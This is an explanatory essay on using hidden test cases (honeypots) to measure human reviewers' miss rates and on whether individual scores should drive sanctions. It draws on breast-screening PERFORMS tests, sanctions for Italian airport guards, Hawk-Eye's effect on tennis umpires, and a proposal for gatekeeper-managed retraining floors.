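British breast screening has given readers private reports since 1991 through a scheme called PERFORMS. Gale, who described the scheme in the early 2000s, explains that readers needed it because only about 7 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer. Someone who read 5,000 cases a year would see fewer than one cancer a week. If they missed one, they might not find out until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening three years later.

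At that time, the scheme worked as follows:

1. The organisers collected difficult recent cases from screening centres. Pathology results confirmed the cancers and benign abnormalities, and normal cases needed three years of follow-up.
2. Experienced radiologists assessed each case independently and agreed on a standard opinion.
3. Each reader received two sets of 60 cases, about six months apart. For every case, they marked any suspicious features, rated their confidence in them, and decided whether to recall the woman.
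4. At the end of a set, readers immediately learned how many cancers they had found and what percentages they had correctly recalled and correctly returned to routine screening. They could then reopen any case and see the pathology.
5. A yearly report compared them with anonymised colleagues in their region and with the national distribution. It included d′ and could show which features the reader tended to overlook. Readers could then request training cases with those features.

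This is close to the report the developer in the example needs. It also required a new set of cases every year, because readers had seen the answers to the old ones.

The final report scored recall decisions against the average opinion of all participants, which Gale considered fairer than the opinions of a few experts. A score based on agreement can't reveal a mistake that most readers share, but the number of cancers found can, because it depends on pathology.

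Readers know that PERFORMS is a test, so its cases are not honeypots, which are hidden in live work. The set also contains far more cancers than a normal session, and no patient is waiting for the result. Gale accepts that readers may behave differently under these conditions and advises caution in drawing conclusions about real screening.

An individual reader shouldn't treat their score on PERFORMS, a test scheme for breast screening readers, as their error rate at work. Among 452 readers in England, the correlations between test results and the same measures in real work were only 0.15 to 0.26. Noise in both measures would weaken the correlations, so the test may be better than they suggest. Still, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) seems to go too far in stating that recent work shows the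 scheme "accurately reflects" real-life reading.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a PERFORMS set could change how people read. In October 2021, the scheme offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that don't require a recall. Of the 409 people who read it, 317 also completed the ordinary sets before and after it, and they recalled significantly fewer cases in the later set. This is encouraging, but the later set may have contained fewer suspicious-looking cases. A lower recall rate is also an improvement only if readers still find the cancers.

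### Who sees the PERFORMS results

In Gale's account, taking part was voluntary and confidential. The organisers analysed results under a user name instead of the reader's own name, and the national committee for quality assurance received anonymised regional figures. The one exception was for readers whose results were poor enough to be a statistical outlier. In those cases, a formal procedure ensured that someone documented the reasons and arranged any necessary training.

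Gale also wrote that the scheme was not meant to serve directly as external quality assurance, but its role has since changed. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes PERFORMS as mandatory, and NHS England's 2024 contract notice, *Breast Screening Test and Training Services*, calls it an "external quality and educational programme" that all readers take twice a year. The PERFORMS website still describes the results as confidential, and readers log in to see them.

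Managers do see data on readers' real work. According to *Breast screening*, each reader's figures appear under a code available to the reader and to the director of breast screening or the lead radiology adviser. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) says that readers should discuss their recall rates, cancers detected and cancers missed at their annual appraisal. It also requires these real-life figures to be compared each year with results from external schemes such as PERFORMS. It doesn't say who makes the comparison, so a reader can't tell from the guidance whether their director will see their test score.

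Before an organisation sends reviewers the first reports on their honeypot accuracy, it should tell them who can open their report, whether it carries their name, and what result would lead someone else to get involved.

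## What happens when the scores are used to judge staff

Once an organisation knows how often each reviewer misses planted faults, someone will suggest rewarding the accurate reviewers and disciplining the rest. This is *performance management*, the use of individual scores to decide on pay, discipline, ranking or dismissal. It gives reviewers a reason to try to raise their scores instead of reviewing well, and when scores come from only a few cases, managers discipline people who were just unlucky.

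### Why reviewers start working for the score

Suppose a company cuts the bonus of any developer who misses more than 20% of faulty honeypot commands. Developers can then lose money for missing honeypots but not for rejecting sound commands, so their safest policy is to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

The lenient reviewer in the signal detection example missed 31% of faulty commands and wrongly rejected 7% of sound ones. To reduce misses to 20% without getting better at recognising faults, this reviewer would have to reject about 12% of sound commands. In a queue with 980 sound commands, that means about 120 false rejections instead of 65. The stricter reviewing would also stop some more real faults. But the bonus rule now determines how cautious the review is, and probably nobody chose that level deliberately.

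Developers can also look for the tests, since recognising them lowers the measured miss rate without changing how they treat real commands. Colleagues can help, because one message describing a planted command lets everyone who hasn't seen it yet recognise it. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a small pool of test questions leads to repeats, which workers then flag. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that crowd workers who cooperate can identify hidden test questions. The workers in their experiment spent more time on the likely tests but didn't neglect the other questions. Looking for tests therefore needn't make the real work worse, but it makes the measured miss rate misleading, because people take more care over the tests than over everything else.

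Sanctions also discourage reviewers from reporting problems with the tests. Houston's forensic analysts get a gift card for explaining how they recognised a planted case. If their pay depended on their scores, reporting a recognisable case would mean giving up an easy correct answer, and many analysts would probably not report it.

When scores are used to judge staff, a falling miss rate could mean that reviewers have become more skilled, more suspicious or better at spotting tests. If they have only become better at spotting tests, the organisation will trust them more even though they catch no more real faults than before.

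### Wage cuts and fuel vouchers at an Italian airport

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes a security company that penalized and rewarded guards based on their threat image projection (TIP) scores. Bassetti spent 13 months observing an international airport in northern Italy and later interviewed 24 of its guards. In autumn 2013, the company began sending a formal letter to every guard who had detected less than 80% of the projected items in a month. These guards had to work extra hours without pay, lost part of their wages, or both. The three guards with the best detection rates won a €50 fuel voucher.

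Guards began pressing the TIP button for nearly every container, except trays that held only shoes or a laptop. Pressing that often catches almost any projection, but it also stops the belt, so queues grew. Colleagues and superiors had taken frequent false alarms as a sign of insecurity and inexperience, but now they accepted them as normal. The company's middle manager told one guard he was right to press.

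A screener who presses the button before looking gets a message, for most bags, that no item was projected. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may wrongly take this message to mean the bag is safe.

A change to the image library was also a cause. At about the same time as the sanctions, the company responsible for the X-ray equipment updated the library to include many nail files and bottles of liquid, some of which passengers are allowed to carry. Guards complained that looking for these items distracted them from looking for weapons, and they pressed the button partly to get the images out of the way. Bassetti's study can't separate the effects of the two changes, and it covers only one airport.

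The guards took their case to the labour inspectorate, and the company replaced the sanctions with a letter assigning low scorers two extra hours of simulator training. The guards kept pressing the button. Detection rates still counted in the test that guards must pass every three years, and even a mild consequence may be enough to sustain the habit, since one guard told Bassetti a year later that he still pressed to avoid a letter.

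Guards had also long shown each other unfamiliar projections, and the vouchers didn't stop them. Two guards discussed an image they knew only as "the three balls". Neither could say what the object was, but both would recognise it as a test next time.

### How umpires' mistakes changed under Hawk-Eye

Tennis offers a larger dataset on people who know their errors may be exposed. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, then shows the answer on a large stadium screen. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared umpires' first calls with Hawk-Eye's records in 109 matches played before players could challenge and 589 played afterwards.

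Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that umpires' mistakes fell by 8%. In the current version of the paper, the drop is 1.1 percentage points for balls landing within 100 mm of the line. That is still about 8% of the original rate, but it isn't statistically significant once the researchers allow for differences between matches. The evidence for a change in the kind of mistake is stronger:

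| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change under review |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 20 mm outside the line** | Umpire calls it in | Up 8.6 percentage points, from about 25% |
| **Up to 20 mm inside the line** | Umpire calls it out | Down 4.1 percentage points |

On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points, or about 23%.

This is probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward for umpires than a wrong "in" call. If a player successfully challenges a wrong "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide in front of the crowd whether to replay the point or award it. Umpires apparently became keener to avoid this. After a public reversal, their close calls later in the match also shifted away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just revealed, and the shift was larger after a wrong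 "out".

The tennis authorities didn't use Hawk-Eye data to evaluate umpires for the first couple of years, so public exposure alone may have changed the mix of errors. Cutting reviewers' pay for misses but not for false rejections would give them an even clearer reason to prefer false rejections.

Whether such a shift does harm depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Almog and colleagues' figures imply that the umpires' response made matters worse only if an uncorrected wrong "in" call was more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected wrong "out" call, assuming that corrections did no harm. An organisation can do the same calculation for misses and false rejections only if it measures both.

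The evidence is limited because tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and the data from before its introduction cover only seven of them. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Hawk-Eye also checks real calls, so umpires had no hidden tests to look for. The study is therefore evidence about how people respond to having their errors exposed, not about how they would treat honeypots.

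### How many good reviewers a simple rule would flag

Suppose 50 reviewers all have a true miss rate of 10%, and each sees 20 faulty honeypots. A rule that flags anyone with four or more misses will flag about 13% of them, or six or seven people, even though all 50 are equally good. If the company applies the rule every quarter, with 20 new faulty honeypots per reviewer, it can expect to flag about 22 of the 50 at least once within a year.

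The rule also finds bad reviewers. If five of the 50 really miss 30% of faulty commands, it will catch four or five of them. But it will flag about six of the other 45 too, so more than half of the people called in to explain themselves will be ordinary reviewers who had bad luck.

With more cases per person, the same 20% limit works far better:

| Rule | Chance of flagging someone who misses 10% | Chance of flagging someone who misses 30% |
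|---|---|---|
| **4 or more misses in 20** | 13% | 89% |
| **20 or more misses in 100** | 0.2% | 99% |

The Italian guards had noticed part of this problem when they objected that the company calculated everyone's monthly percentage in the same way, however little time a guard had spent at the X-ray screen. A guard who truly detects 90% of projections and sees ten in a month has a 7% chance of falling below 80%. For an equally good guard who sees 50, the chance is about 1%. Over a year, the guard who sees ten a month would more likely than not receive at least one letter.

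Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for individuals, including compulsory extra training, should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. On average across the four years they studied, a screener's score needed 214 projections to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The average screener at their airport saw about 58 a month, so a sanction based on one month's score would have used roughly a quarter of the projections needed for 0.8.

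### The case for acting on individual scores

Passengers can't choose who screens the bags on their flight, and patients rarely know who read their scans, so they rely on the organisation to put competent people in those jobs. Suppose a reviewer has missed 60 of 200 varied and well-checked honeypots, while colleagues miss about 10%. The chance that a reviewer who truly misses 10% would do this badly is far below one in a billion. If the organisation does nothing, it knowingly lets this reviewer miss about three times as many faults like these as a typical colleague would.

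Private feedback may not solve the problem. It depends on the reviewer reading the report, believing it and changing, and the people who most need to change may be the most confident that they don't need to. An organisation that promises never to look at individual scores can't use them to see when a reviewer fails to improve. Screeners with lower TIP scores also did worse in covert tests, so the scores are not arbitrary.

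There is also evidence that consequences can improve work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, adding warnings and bonuses to openly marked test questions further improved labelling quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards based on test questions made workers more accurate. The tennis umpires also improved on moderately close calls. When balls landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line, their mistake rate fell by about two percentage points from an initial 8–9%, for both serves and other shots.

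This argument shows that someone must be able to act on an individual's results at least sometimes, but it is weaker support for sanctions. Retraining, closer supervision or a move to other work can all protect the public from a reviewer who misses too much, while cutting reviewers' wages does not teach them to recognise a bomb. Money probably helps most in quick online tasks, where errors often come from carelessness and workers don't need to hunt for the test questions because they are openly marked.

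### What airports and labelling platforms do

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP performance falls below a threshold. Buser and colleagues add that these screeners often have to recertify before they can screen bags again, and that some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

Data-labelling companies often respond to low scores by excluding the worker immediately. *Replicating and Scaling up Qualitative Analysis using Crowdsourcing* (2017) describes using about 20% of the questions as tests and removing workers who do badly on them, a strategy also used in the study itself. A company that can replace a worker within minutes loses very little from a mistaken exclusion, but the worker loses income and may never learn which answers were supposedly wrong.

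Qure.ai, with only three annotators, is more careful. Khan reports pass marks of 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and fact extraction, and calls them educated guesses. The system stores each score with the pass mark that applied at the time, so raising the pass mark later can't turn an old pass into a failure. Flawed work on the ordinary recordings goes back to the annotator to correct.

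### What aviation does with pilots' errors

Aviation has long had ways to learn from errors without punishing the people who made them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

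The bargain makes sense because the regulator would otherwise never hear about most of these events. But a honeypot system records errors whether or not the reviewer cooperates. By not punishing those errors, an organisation gets more natural behaviour from reviewers and information that only they have, such as which tests looked fake, which answer keys seem wrong, and which real command they approved and regretted a minute later.

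Flight data monitoring is a closer parallel. Airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights to find risky patterns, such as landing approaches flown too fast. In American programmes, usually only a *gatekeeper*, often from the pilots' union, can link a recording to the crew. The gatekeeper can ask the pilots what happened, while managers see trends without names. A honeypot programme could appoint someone similar.

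### Who should see what

An organisation that wants neither sanctions nor complete secrecy has several options, and each depends on keeping certain information from certain people.

| | What the reviewer sees | What the manager sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private scores with team totals** | Their own cases and error rates | Error rates for the whole team | The manager can't identify a dangerous reviewer |
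| **Separate competence test** | Their honeypot report and their test result | The test result only | People know they are being tested |
| **Floor that triggers retraining** | Their own rates and the floor | Who is below the floor, after enough cases | Some reason to game the score remains |

Private scores remove most of the reason to cheat, but only if managers can't work them out. If a night shift has only one reviewer, its weekly total is that reviewer's score. The ordinary approval log usually records who made each decision, so a manager with access to both the log and the list of planted cases can work out everyone's score in a few minutes. The gatekeeper should therefore keep the list from managers, who should receive totals only for groups large enough to hide each person's score.

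A separate competence test lets the organisation set a standard openly. Everyone answers the same cases, knows what is at stake and can appeal against the result. But a developer who approves commands by reflex at work may read every word during a test, and breast screening readers' scores on the PERFORMS test correlate only weakly with their performance in real work. A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. At Bassetti's airport, government inspectors asked guards to screen four complicated bags in under 30 seconds and to stop the belt only for a bomb. When an inspector corrected one guard for stopping it to examine a tangle of cables, the guard complained that the job was security and not a race.

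The two measures stay separate only if honeypot scores have no influence on the test result. The Italian guards' scores counted in the test they took every three years, which helps explain why the guards kept pressing the button.

A floor deals with reviewers whom the other two arrangements may not catch. The main difficulty is timing, because a reviewer who gets three faulty honeypots a day takes about 34 working days to see 100. If 2% of the 100 commands they review each day are faulty, a reviewer who misses 30% of the faulty ones will let about 20 through in that time, compared with about seven for a colleague who misses 10%.

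The organisation can shorten the wait by checking in two stages. A reviewer who missed four of the first 20 honeypots would only get more of them, say ten a day instead of three, and the gatekeeper would then judge the reviewer on the next 100, which would take ten working days. The first 20 shouldn't count again, because they triggered the second stage and the reviewer may just have been unlucky. Almost certainly none of the six or seven ordinary reviewers whom the first stage flags by chance would miss 20 of the next 100, while someone who truly misses 30% would fail both stages nearly nine times in ten. Reviewers may also get better at spotting faults when they see them more often, so the floor for the second stage should come from colleagues who worked at the same seeding rate.

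The minimum standard needs to limit false rejections as well as misses, with false rejections measured on honeypots that should pass. Otherwise, a baggage screener could get a perfect score by flagging every bag. Reviewers should also be able to see the cases they missed and challenge the answer key before their scores have any consequences. Nobody should fail because of a standard introduced after they did the work.

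The best arrangement for most organisations is probably to give reviewers private reports and managers team totals, with the gatekeeper naming a reviewer to a manager only when that person has fallen below the floor in both stages. The manager learns that the reviewer needs retraining and which kind of fault they miss, but doesn't get a score to rank or pay people by. During retraining, a colleague should check the reviewer's approvals or take over the riskiest cases. If the reviewer still misses too much afterwards, the organisation should use an open competence test and an expert audit of their real decisions to decide whether they can stay in the role.
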